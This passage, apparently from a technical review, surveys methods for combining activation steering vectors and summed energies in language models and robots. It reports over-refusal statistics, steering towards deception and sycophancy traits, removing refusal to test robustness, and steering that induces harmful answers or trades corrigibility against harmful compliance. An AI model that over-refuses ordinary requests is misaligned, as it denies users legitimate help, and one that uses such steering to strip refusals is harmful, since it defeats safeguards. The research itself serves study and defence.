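where u₁ and u₂ are the trait directions and r is the part unrelated to either. The program then replaces c₁ and c₂ with target values. Changing one coordinate leaves the other alone, but the later layers still receive a hidden state built from two overlapping directions. Warmth stayed well below its unsteered level.

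Across five pairs of strongly correlated traits, Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other trait's vector. This variation, which includes both side effects and interactions, averaged 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with the new method. Setting the levels one after the other, without separate coordinates, gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. Separate coordinates made the order irrelevant, but most of the improvement came from setting levels instead of adding vectors.

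### Rotating instead of adding

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) also try to avoid plain sums. They point out that steering vectors differ in length, by up to 2.8 times at one layer they examined, so the longest can dominate the sum. The vectors' directions can also conflict or overlap. The vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at one layer, while those for casual and empathetic tones had one of 0.46.

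ORBIT keeps the length of the hidden state fixed and changes its direction:

1. For each trait, find a plane in the space of hidden states, spanned by the difference-of-means vector and the main direction of the remaining variation between paired examples.
2. Merge the planes into one subspace.
3. For the current token, measure how strongly the hidden state points against each trait, and use that as the trait's weight. A trait that the state already favours gets a weight of zero.
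4. Add the trait directions using these weights to get a target direction.
5. Rotate the part of the hidden state inside the subspace until it points along the target, and leave the rest unchanged.

An optional boost then adds a vector for each trait, scaled by the same weights. The program repeats the whole procedure twice in every layer.

The weights don't remove a conflict between opposed directions. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8), as in the image safety example, and the part of the hidden state inside the subspace is (−2, 1). Its component is −2 along a and 2 along b, so only a gets any weight. The rotation turns the state into (2.24, 0), which corrects the first trait but reverses the second, because the component along b is now −1.34. The next rotation may turn the state back towards b and reverse the first trait again.

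Ghasemi and colleagues tested sets of tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and character traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). A language model scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the answers showed the requested traits. The table gives the average scores for steering towards three at once.

| Model and traits | Unsteered | Vectors added | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
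| Llama 3B, tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen 7B, tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama 8B, tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| Llama 3B, character | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen 7B, character | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama 8B, character | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT scored much higher than addition on character traits, but still below 4 out of 10. It had no advantage on tones in two of the three models. Average scores also don't show when a single tone gets worse. With three tones in the smallest model, the weakest tone fell about one point below its unsteered level under both methods.

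The boost seems to matter more than the rotation. For pairs of character traits in Qwen, the score was 2.1 with no steering (ordinary addition at zero strength), 2.4 with rotation alone, and 3.5 with the boost included. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding vectors, but only at tokens that pointed the wrong way. Ghasemi and colleagues also searched for a suitable boost strength for each combination of traits, so a designer who adds a trait has to tune the whole set again.

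### Gates and learned combinations

Other methods also vary the strength from token to token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a gate to an existing steering method. The gate is a simple classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how closely a token's hidden state resembles examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the program scales the steering by that number. With two gated vectors, the update is

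h + g_a a + g_b b

and the interaction at that token is about g_a g_b aᵀHb. If the gates are rarely open on the same token, this product stays small, although the model can still carry the effect of one vector to later tokens.

However, gates create a new way for drives to interact. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each gate on hidden states from the unsteered model, but in use the gate receives states already changed by steering at earlier layers. This does little harm with a single drive, because a state that has already moved away from the unwanted behaviour gets a smaller push. With two drives, the vector for one could open or close the gate for the other.

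Some methods use training to combine traits. MAT-Steer (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns the vectors and their gates together and encourages the vectors to be nearly orthogonal. K-Steering (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) trains one classifier for all the traits and moves the hidden state along its gradient. Radevski and colleagues (2026) steer through the input instead. They train special tokens to control how behaviours combine, using self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs. Ghasemi and colleagues object that all these methods must be retrained when the set of traits changes.

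Results for learned combinations vary widely depending on who ran the test. Ogasawara and colleagues quote the original MAT-Steer results, which show gains of 8.5 to 12 percentage points on tests of social bias, toxicity and truthfulness. When Ghasemi and colleagues compared methods on pairs of character traits, MAT-Steer scored 1.51 out of 10, compared with 1.42 without steering and 3.08 for ORBIT. The two evaluations used different traits and measures, and developers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

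### A trained energy over activations

A steering vector pushes every hidden state in the same direction. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026) replace the vector with a small network that assigns an energy E(h) to each hidden state. They collected hidden states while a model responded to harmless and harmful requests. They counted helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones as good behaviour, and the reverse as bad. They then trained the network to assign lower energy to states from good responses than to states from bad ones.

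While the model writes, the program moves each hidden state a short distance downhill:

h′ = h − η∇E(h)

where η is the step size. States that already belong to good answers should lie in a flat region of low energy and barely move.

On one benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, this raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 57.3% to 82.6%. The model's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 10.0% on one test and fell from 10.7% to 9.4% on another. With AdaSteer, the closest competing method, the model answered 81.1% of the harmless requests, but its compliance with harmful ones rose to 13.0% and 13.5%. The older Llama 2 7B Chat went from answering 14.8% of the harmless requests to answering 78.4%, while its compliance with harmful requests was unchanged on one test and rose from 1.6% to 2.5% on the other.

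Jiang and colleagues handled safety and helpfulness, two goals that often conflict, with a single energy trained on examples of both. If they had trained a separate energy for each goal and added the two, the gradients would add exactly, but the later layers would still receive two pushes, a = −η∇E₁ and b = −η∇E₂, with the same interaction aᵀHb as any other pair of vectors. An energy defined on hidden states also has a different meaning from one defined on finished texts. One downhill step without noise does not sample hidden states in proportion to exp(−E), and a hidden state with low energy does not guarantee a text with any particular probability.

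### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. Suppose a trait scores 20 without steering, 80 with its own vector and 55 when a second vector is added. Ghasemi and colleagues compare combined steering with no steering, so they would record a gain of 35 points. Subbiah and colleagues compare it with a single vector, so they would record a loss of 25. Kang and colleagues compare it with prompting, so they would call it a success if prompting scored 50 and a failure if prompting scored 60. Unsteered scores can also differ between studies. On the toxicity benchmark Toxigen, the MAT-Steer paper reported an unsteered score of 48.1, while Ogasawara and colleagues measured 89.0 using the same scoring code.

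Results also depend on the layer and strength at which the vectors are added. When Ghasemi and colleagues added the vectors for humour and sycophancy in Llama 8B, the trait score ranged from 0.7 to 6.1 depending on the layer, and coherence at the best layer was only 50. Doubling the calibrated strength for this pair lowered coherence from 92 to 73. Kang and colleagues succeeded in adding vectors at separate layers, while Subbiah and colleagues got poor results. These findings are compatible because, in Llama 8B, Kang and colleagues used layers eight apart and Subbiah and colleagues used layers at most four apart.

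The choice of traits may matter most. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, using the same layer, strength and judge throughout. They counted a trait as suppressed if its score was more than 20 points lower with both vectors than with its own vector alone. The table sorts the pairs by whether they included a default, a trait the model already expressed strongly without steering.

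| Pair | Both traits kept | One suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No default | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The model shows its default traits with little steering, so the last row is the best test of combining two vectors, and only 35 of its 120 pairs kept both traits. Zeng and colleagues ran every vector at the highest strength they had tried, where interactions should be large, so milder steering might preserve more pairs. But strength, which was the same for every pair, can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. A study of only two or three pairs could therefore report almost any result, depending on the traits chosen. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because 19 traits form 969 triples as well as 171 pairs. A study of 67 behaviours, discussed in the next section, examines how far measurements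 that take less computation, such as cosine similarity, can replace those tests.

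## Can the side effects of a steering vector be predicted before it is used?

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) presents a measure for predicting whether a vector will change the behaviour it was built for, which is easier than predicting its side effects. The measure divides the squared length of the vector by the spread of hidden states within the two sets of examples. Across six models and 38 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector worked. But it uses only examples of the target behaviour, so it cannot predict what else will change.

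Designers have often used cosine similarity to predict side effects, expecting a steering vector to affect another behaviour if the two behaviours' vectors point in similar directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* and found that cosine similarity explains little about the side effects. They also proposed a forecast that needs only the unsteered model's ordinary output.

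### Sixty-seven behaviours

Their list of 67 behaviours ranges from empathy and the use of analogies to writing tests for code and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-averages vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added these vectors, one at a time, at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure for each vector was:

1. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays coherent.
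2. Generate four answers at each of five strengths for 96 prompts. The prompts cover six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, so that each behaviour has a chance to appear.
3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes and multiply by the width of the range.

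The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If empathy scores rise from 2.0 at one end of the steering range to 2.3 at the other, the entry is 0.3. The range runs from suppressing a behaviour to strengthening it, so turning the vector on from zero would produce about half that change. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers.

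Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the test could detect. In the smallest model, the vector for explaining policies raised initiative by 1.09 points. The vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours in that model, while the one for detecting harmful intent affected nine.

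Several checks suggest that these effects are real. In a small test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86, and a second judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first's. But when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, the two orderings met the agreement threshold on only four of 15 behaviours. The matrix therefore reliably records what judge models detect, but people might see some of the effects differently.

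### Longer or shorter answers

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Vectors that increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching also reduced minimal answers and punchy writing, and other vectors did the reverse. Ong and colleagues describe this pattern as a contrast between elaboration and terseness.

The elaboration pattern seems to come from the steering, not from the judge giving longer answers higher scores, which could produce a similar pattern. In unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The elaboration pattern also remained after the researchers removed the usual effect of length on the judge's scores.

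This pattern matters when vectors are combined, because vectors chosen for unrelated purposes can share a side effect. If four vectors each raised initiative by 0.25 points on a four-point scale and the effects added, together they would raise it by a full point, although each vector might look acceptable when tested alone.

However, other patterns contributed more than elaboration to roughly half of the significant effects. Most effects on safety behaviours fell outside the elaboration pattern in the two Gemma models but within it in Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume that controlling answer length will protect safety, or that a result from one model will hold in another.

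### Why cosine similarity fails

Some pairs of behaviours had opposite effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts randomly in half, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

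This asymmetry can arise even if every effect is linear. Suppose the effect of a vector v on behaviour B is v · r_B, where r_B, the readout, describes how changes in the hidden state affect B. Take two vectors and two readouts:

a = (1, 0)  b = (0, 1)

r_A = (1, −½)  r_B = (½, 1)

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but a also raises B by ½, while b lowers A by ½. The cosine similarity of a and b is 0, which predicts no side effect in either direction. Another similarity measure would also fail. The similarity of a to b equals that of b to a, so the measure must predict the same side effect in both directions.

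Two steering vectors can also affect each other's target traits by different amounts. In the counselling example from Ogasawara and colleagues, the vector against sycophancy sharply lowered warmth, but the warmth vector barely changed sycophancy.

Ong and colleagues compared ordinary cosine similarity with several variants, including one that adjusts for the directions in which hidden states normally vary. The table shows how much of the variation in side effects each measure explained for behaviours not used in the fit.

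| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that moved their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Pairs with opposite effects | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best variant | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The best variant differed between models, and choosing it required the measured matrix, so even these figures overstate how well the method predicts side effects. In a smaller test that added each vector at its own layer, cosine similarity had no predictive value. Vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not have a more positive effect on refusal in any model, so low similarity to that vector, a common safety check, is no evidence that steering leaves refusal intact.

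Geometry also leaves out how often a model uses two features together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at once. They define the interference between two features as

overlap × frequency of joint activity × average product of their strengths when both are active

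Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 do not interfere if they are never active together, while features with a similarity of only 0.1 can interfere if they are often strongly active at once. This work measures how features combine to reconstruct a hidden state and does not test behaviour, but it identifies a factor that cosine similarity leaves out, which is how often and how strongly features are active together.

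### A forecast from ordinary text

The forecasting method represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. Record the hidden states at the layer where the vector would go in and at a layer four or five steps later, and have the judge score all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r to predict the judge's score from the later hidden state.
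3. Fit a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of a vector v, calculate (Wv) · r. A positive result means that the vector should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one that it should weaken it.

In the example above, the readouts serve as the probes, and W leaves each vector unchanged. The forecast uses a vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so it can predict that steering the first behaviour increases the second while steering the second decreases the first. It also covers effects on behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

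Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured effects they had held out, using only the 37 to 46 behaviours in each model that the probes could reliably detect. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecasts had the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct for 50% to 58%.

Cosine similarity predicted the correct sign for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it flagged, and the differences from the new method were within statistical error. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are far below the maximum of 0.79 to 0.91 set by the reliability of the measurements.

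Missed effects may matter more to an auditor than wrong signs. The forecast flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it got the sign right for at least 90% of these. Flagging half of all effects would still miss about a third of the largest ones.

The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behaviour, which explained 34% to 49% of the variation, than on the steered behaviour, which explained 5% to 15%. Listing the behaviours that moved most under other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. An auditor could use such a list to decide what to check and the forecast to predict the direction of change, but compiling the list requires steering experiments.

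Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the steering and gave the probes the actual change in the hidden state, the predictions improved modestly in one model and hardly at all in the other two. Better probes would therefore probably improve the predictions more than a better map would.

### One vector at a time

No experiment in the study adds two vectors at once, so accurate forecasts for single vectors would not establish how pairs behave. The method could not detect an interaction anyway, because it is linear:

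(W(a + b)) · r = (Wa) · r + (Wb) · r

A first-order estimate always predicts that two vectors' side effects will add exactly, because it includes the gradient terms g·a and g·b from the previous section but leaves out the interaction term aᵀHb.

The measured scores followed nearly straight lines as the strength of a single vector increased. A formal test rejected a straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but curves fit only slightly better. This is evidence that aᵀHa, the curvature along one vector, is small. It is only weak evidence about aᵀHb, the interaction between two vectors, because two vectors can interact even when neither shows curvature alone, as in the earlier example with the output xy.

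The 52 working vectors in one Gemma model form 1,326 pairs. Measuring each pair directly with the same number of answers, 1,920, would take about 2.5 million answers and test only one ratio of strengths per pair. Developers probably can't safely skip this step, because many pairs suppressed each other in the earlier tests of combined traits.

### Side effects on safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) examined a narrower set of behaviours with established tests. Their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine behaviours: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. They steered the first five with five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured changes in all the others.

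Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, declined most, by up to 76%. Average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%, so a developer who checked only general ability could miss most of the damage. Removing refusal, which the researchers included to test robustness to attack, also lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%, though this effect varied greatly between models.

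Developers might well want to steer a model to hallucinate less, but doing so shifted political opinions by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination in Llama also had opposite effects on the other kind, one reducing it and the other making it worse. Side effects therefore depend on both the vector and the model, so replacing one honesty vector with another would require new tests.

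*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors derived from one narrow kind of unsafe example also made models give harmful answers in unrelated domains. In the main experiment, the steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, while the unsteered model almost never gave them. The effect appeared in several model families, but its severity varied with the model, layer and steering strength.

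Harmful answers became more common as strength increased, then less common once the text began to lose coherence. Testing a vector only at very high strength could make it look safer than it is at moderate strength. Earlier studies disagreed about whether steering effects spread this widely, possibly because they built and applied the vectors differently.

### Making vectors orthogonal

Removing the overlap between two vectors may not prevent side effects, because even orthogonal vectors can affect each other's behaviours, as a and b do in the example above. To stop a from changing B, a designer would have to make a orthogonal to the readout r_B. Replacing a with (0.8, −0.4) does this, and in this case the vector still raises A by 1. With a real model, the designer would need an accurate readout for every behaviour worth protecting, and the vector would still interact with other vectors.

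*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual remedy on deliberately created side effects. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explained science like a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Without steering, the trained model did not display the second behaviour. When steered towards duck-like explanations, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of its answers to questions about friendship, whereas a model not trained on the documents did not discourage them.

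They then removed the steering vector's component along the vector for the second behaviour. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 60% of answers for Ducky, and up to 70% and 80% for the other two characters. These figures are rough estimates, because they are the highest rates across many layers and strengths and there were only ten test questions per behaviour. Still, they show that the link did not depend only on overlap between the two vectors.

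The experiment also shows a gap in forecasts based on ordinary output, because a probe has no examples to learn from if the unsteered model never displays a behaviour. Hahm and colleagues found that behaviours can even become linked indirectly. They trained a model on some documents that linked one behaviour to a second and others that linked the second to a third. Further training on the first behaviour then brought out the third in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document had described those two together.

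Interference also remained after orthogonalising in a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, which Ong and colleagues cite. Ogasawara and colleagues found some remaining interference in their experiments too. This may be partly because few of their training examples were warm without being sycophantic, even after they separated the two directions, and orthogonalising can't add such examples.

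Suppressing sycophancy may also make a model less likely to change its mind when someone gives it a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) includes a preliminary experiment that makes the directions for unjustified yielding and justified updating orthogonal, but does not present this as a full solution.

### Reducing the damage

Weakening a steering vector usually reduces its side effects, but also its intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and whenever an activation steering method produced a stronger effect than prompting, it also did more damage overall. However, steering lets an operator adjust the strength continuously and reach stronger effects than prompting can.

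Good results in testing may not carry over to new prompts. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference-of-averages method raised the score for the intended concept by 0.31 points out of 2 in English and by the same amount on average across four other languages. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

Siu and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first rejects a vector if it changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Without this filter, unintended changes often more than doubled. The second applies the vector only when a prompt resembles the cases it is meant for. For refusal, this worked as well as unfiltered steering, with much smaller side effects. For bias, it worked poorly because ordinary prompts looked so similar to the target cases that the safeguard applied the vector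 to them too.

A more ambitious remedy changes the part of the model that receives the vector. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace one block of the network with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. They add a temporary steering vector while training the transcoder, with three aims: the vector should strengthen the target behaviour, the steered model should answer harmful requests as the original would, and the unsteered model should behave as before. They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and build a new one by an ordinary method.

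Their target was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which many designers would want as a safety value. The table shows results for a difference-of-averages vector. The first three rows give the average probability that the model chooses the answer that accepts correction, and the last three give the share of harmful requests it fulfilled.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
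|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible, unsteered | 77.1% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| Corrigible, steered | 80.3% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Corrigible, steered with transcoder | 79.5% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| Harmful, unsteered | 11.4% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Harmful, steered | 45.9% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Harmful, steered with transcoder | 14.5% | 14.4% | 12.3% |

In the smallest model, steering raised corrigibility by about three percentage points but also quadrupled the rate of compliance with harmful requests. The transcoder removed most of this side effect and kept most of the gain. The harmful requests came from three datasets not used in training, so the protection extended to new examples. The benefit was less consistent in Llama, where the transcoder made no clear difference to compliance when the steering method already included its own protection against harmful requests.

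This protection has to be trained with examples of both the target and the behaviour to preserve. Yu, Liu and colleagues used the same target for training and testing, and preserved only one other behaviour. A typical vector in Ong and colleagues' matrix had more than 20 side effects, so a designer would first have to decide which ones matter. Adding a second drive could mean retraining the transcoder with examples of both drives switched on.

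## How have summed drives fared in robots and in proposed agent designs?

Roboticists were adding drives together long before diffusion models existed. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) steered a robot arm with an artificial potential field, an energy defined over positions that is low at the goal and high near obstacles. The robot moves toward lower energy.

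### One pull and several pushes

Khatib's energy has a term for the goal and a term for each obstacle:

goal: ½k × (distance to goal)²

obstacle: ½η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ < ρ₀, otherwise 0

Here ρ is the shortest distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the range of its influence, and k and η set the strengths. The obstacle's energy grows without limit as the arm approaches its surface and has no effect beyond ρ₀. The program takes the gradient of each term and adds the resulting forces. Similar terms keep the joints within their limits. Khatib's arm used a camera to avoid moving obstacles in real time.

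Khatib also pointed out a weakness. In a cluttered space the summed energy can have local minima, where the robot comes to rest before it reaches the goal. A single obstacle is enough to produce one. Put the goal at the origin and a long obstacle across the way at x = 2:

E = (x² + y²)/2 + 10 exp(−2(x − 2)² − y²/8)

A robot that starts at (4, 0) and moves downhill in energy stops near (3.16, 0). There the goal pulls it left with a force of 3.16, the obstacle pushes it right with equal force, and any small move raises the energy. Each term works when tested alone, since the goal term brings the robot to the origin and the obstacle term drives it away from the obstacle.

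The robot has room to go round either end of the obstacle, but every detour requires it to move to a higher energy. A route close to the obstacle raises the obstacle term, and a wide detour through (2, 5) takes the robot further from the goal, which raises the goal term to 14.5. Even the easiest way round reaches an energy of 9.8, compared with 8.0 at the start and 5.7 in the trap. The robot's search rule is at fault, because an exact sampler for exp(−E) would land on the trap's side of the obstacle only about once in a thousand draws.

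A planner that evaluates whole routes avoids the trap. It could, for example, penalize distance from the goal only at the end of a route, and count the obstacle penalty only where it is largest.

| Route | Goal term at the end | Highest obstacle term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the obstacle | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop at (3.16, 0) | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Round the end, through (2, 5) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

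The planner now chooses the detour, partly because it compares complete routes and partly because the goal term no longer penalises moving away from the goal for a while. Khatib similarly suggested having a high-level planner choose intermediate goals and using the potential field to control the motion between them.

### What happened on a real robot

In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) describe four problems they found while running potential fields on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram wheeled robot. They entered the obstacles into its map by hand so they could repeat each run.

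The first problem was local minima, where the robot gets stuck, for example inside a U-shaped obstacle. Simple escape rules tended to produce poor routes, so Koren and Borenstein had a global planner take over whenever this happened. The second problem was that the robot could turn away from a doorway it could fit through. Each side of the door frame correctly pushes the robot away, but the two pushes add up to a force pointing straight back from the opening, so the robot turns away unless the goal's pull is strong enough.

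The other two problems were oscillation beside obstacles and more severe oscillation in narrow corridors. CARMEL adjusted smoothly when one wall of a wide corridor jutted out. In a narrow corridor, the same change made it swing from side to side until it crashed. Koren and Borenstein derived a condition for stable motion, in which the cube of the clearance must exceed a quantity proportional to the robot's speed. Doubling the speed therefore requires about 26% more clearance. They complained that most researchers tested potential fields in simulation or at low speeds, which hid the problem. They abandoned the method.

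Another fix restricts the shape of the terms. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* builds the field from harmonic functions, whose value at any point is the average of the values on a small circle around it, so they can't have a lowest point in open space where a robot would get trapped. Sums of harmonic functions are also harmonic, so adding an obstacle can't create a new trap. The method requires a known environment.

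### Learning energies over whole paths

In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) still summed potentials, but over complete trajectories rather than positions. They trained a diffusion model on solved planning problems so that successful trajectories have low energy. Gradual denoising helps the planner avoid local minima, and the randomness in that process lets it find several different routes.

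Adding the energies lets the planner handle more obstacles than it saw in training. If it was trained on scenes with four obstacles and a new scene has six, it can evaluate the energy once for obstacles 1 to 4 and once for obstacles 3 to 6, then add the results. This counts obstacles 3 and 4 twice, which is harmless if the energy only separates allowed paths from forbidden ones.

Luo and colleagues note that the sum is exact if the constraints are independent, which holds when all allowed trajectories are equally likely. If the training data are biased towards short paths, the sum counts that bias twice, just as a plain sum of image models counts realism twice. The summed planner can still produce plans with collisions, so the program adds noise to a faulty plan, removes the noise, and replaces the colliding sections with any collision-free ones it finds.

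Some systems now combine older potential-field methods with learned models. In *Real-Time Adaptive Motion Planning via Point Cloud-Guided, Energy-Based Diffusion and Potential Fields* (2025), a learned model generates trajectories and a potential field then pushes them away from obstacles.

### Two policies for the same task

Robot policies that choose actions by diffusion can also be added. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, combined two trained policies by taking a weighted average of their scores at each denoising step. On six simulated two-armed tasks, the policy using camera images succeeded 46% of the time, the one using 3D point clouds 65%, and the combination 70%. On a real robot placing bottles, the two policies succeeded in 7 and 11 of 20 attempts, and the combination in 13.

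The benefit depended heavily on the task. This table gives results from another set of simulated tasks, with the best of nine mixing weights in the last column.

| Task | Camera policy | Point-cloud policy | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 86% |
| Place two shoes | 8% | 23% | 20% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 76% | 61% |

Mixing two policies helped when both were reasonably good, and the best weight varied by task. Cao and colleagues ran the robot at each weight and kept the one with the most successes. If they reported those same runs, some of the improvement is due to luck.

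These results are weak evidence about combining drives, because both policies had the same goal. Their scores are two imperfect estimates of one correct score, and averaging cancels part of the error. If the errors are independent and equally large, an even average halves their variance. Two drives with different goals don't have a common correct score, so averaging them produces a compromise instead.

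Another result suggests that success did not depend on whether the policies were combined with a rule for "and" or a rule for "or". For one pair of policies, the average success rate over four tasks was 41% with a weighted average, 65% with the "and" rule, and 64% with the "or" rule. If the tasks had required satisfying two separate goals, the "and" rule should have done much better than the "or" rule.

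### Staying upright and staying on target

A humanoid robot carrying a box has two requirements that can conflict: it must follow its instructions and it must not fall over. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, gave each of several trained policies an energy with a term for each requirement:

E = −log F − log C

F is the predicted probability that the robot stays up for the next second, and C is the probability that it achieves the target movement, given that it stays up. Because C is conditional on the robot staying up, the product of F and C is the probability of doing both, without assuming that the two are independent. Ye and colleagues train one model for F on all runs and another for C on only the runs in which the robot stayed up.

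The program adjusts the command given to each policy to lower this energy, then chooses a policy. Under a separate rule, if the current policy's F stays below 0.9 for several consecutive checks, the program looks for a policy above that threshold. The table shows how often a simulated robot with two policies to choose from survived a sudden push of 3 metres per second.

| Selection rule | Survived while walking | Survived while standing |
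|---|---|---|
| Both terms and the threshold | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Staying-up term and the threshold | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| Both terms, no threshold | 82.8% | 65.6% |
| Target term only, no threshold | 78.9% | 58.6% |

The threshold was responsible for most of the improvement. One reason is that a sum lets accuracy make up for risk. A policy with F = 0.5 and C = 0.9 has a joint success probability of 0.45, while one with F = 0.99 and C = 0.4 has only 0.40, so the sum favors the policy that falls half the time, whereas the threshold rejects it. Speed probably matters too, because without the threshold the program switches policies only after another policy's energy advantage has built up.

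Adding a policy to the system requires training only that policy's energy models, which took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. A new policy specialised for standing reduced standing errors with almost no effect on walking. Ye and colleagues did not test adding a third requirement to the energy.

### A guided policy with no known distribution

In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) added a single guidance term to π₀, a robot policy with three billion parameters. They wanted a policy trained on one robot arm to work on arms with slower or weaker motors. They trained a classifier to distinguish successful movements on the new arm from those on the original, and added the classifier's gradient at each denoising step.

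In simulation, this raised average success from 72% to 80% across 12 combinations of task set and modified controller. Results were mixed for arms with other faults. When one wrist joint was locked, success fell from 68.5% to 36%, because the guided plans included wrist rotations that the joint couldn't make. Han and Niranjani originally tested 12 altered arms on one set of tasks, some with changed controllers and some with other faults, and the average gain was only 0.3 percentage points. Their rule for deciding in advance when to use guidance, which they registered before testing it, was right in only five of eight clear cases.

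They state that with these settings they sample "from no known distribution". One cause is the guidance weight, which is often above 1 and so creates the mismatch between adding noise and multiplying distributions described earlier. Another is a cap that limits each correction to 20% of the policy's own step. The cap was active in 71% of guidance calls on one task. It may well make the robot safer, but nobody can predict what the guided policy will do from the energy terms alone. There was only one added drive, so interaction between added drives did not cause this.

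### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed building whole agents around a summed cost. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, describes a system that chooses its actions as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
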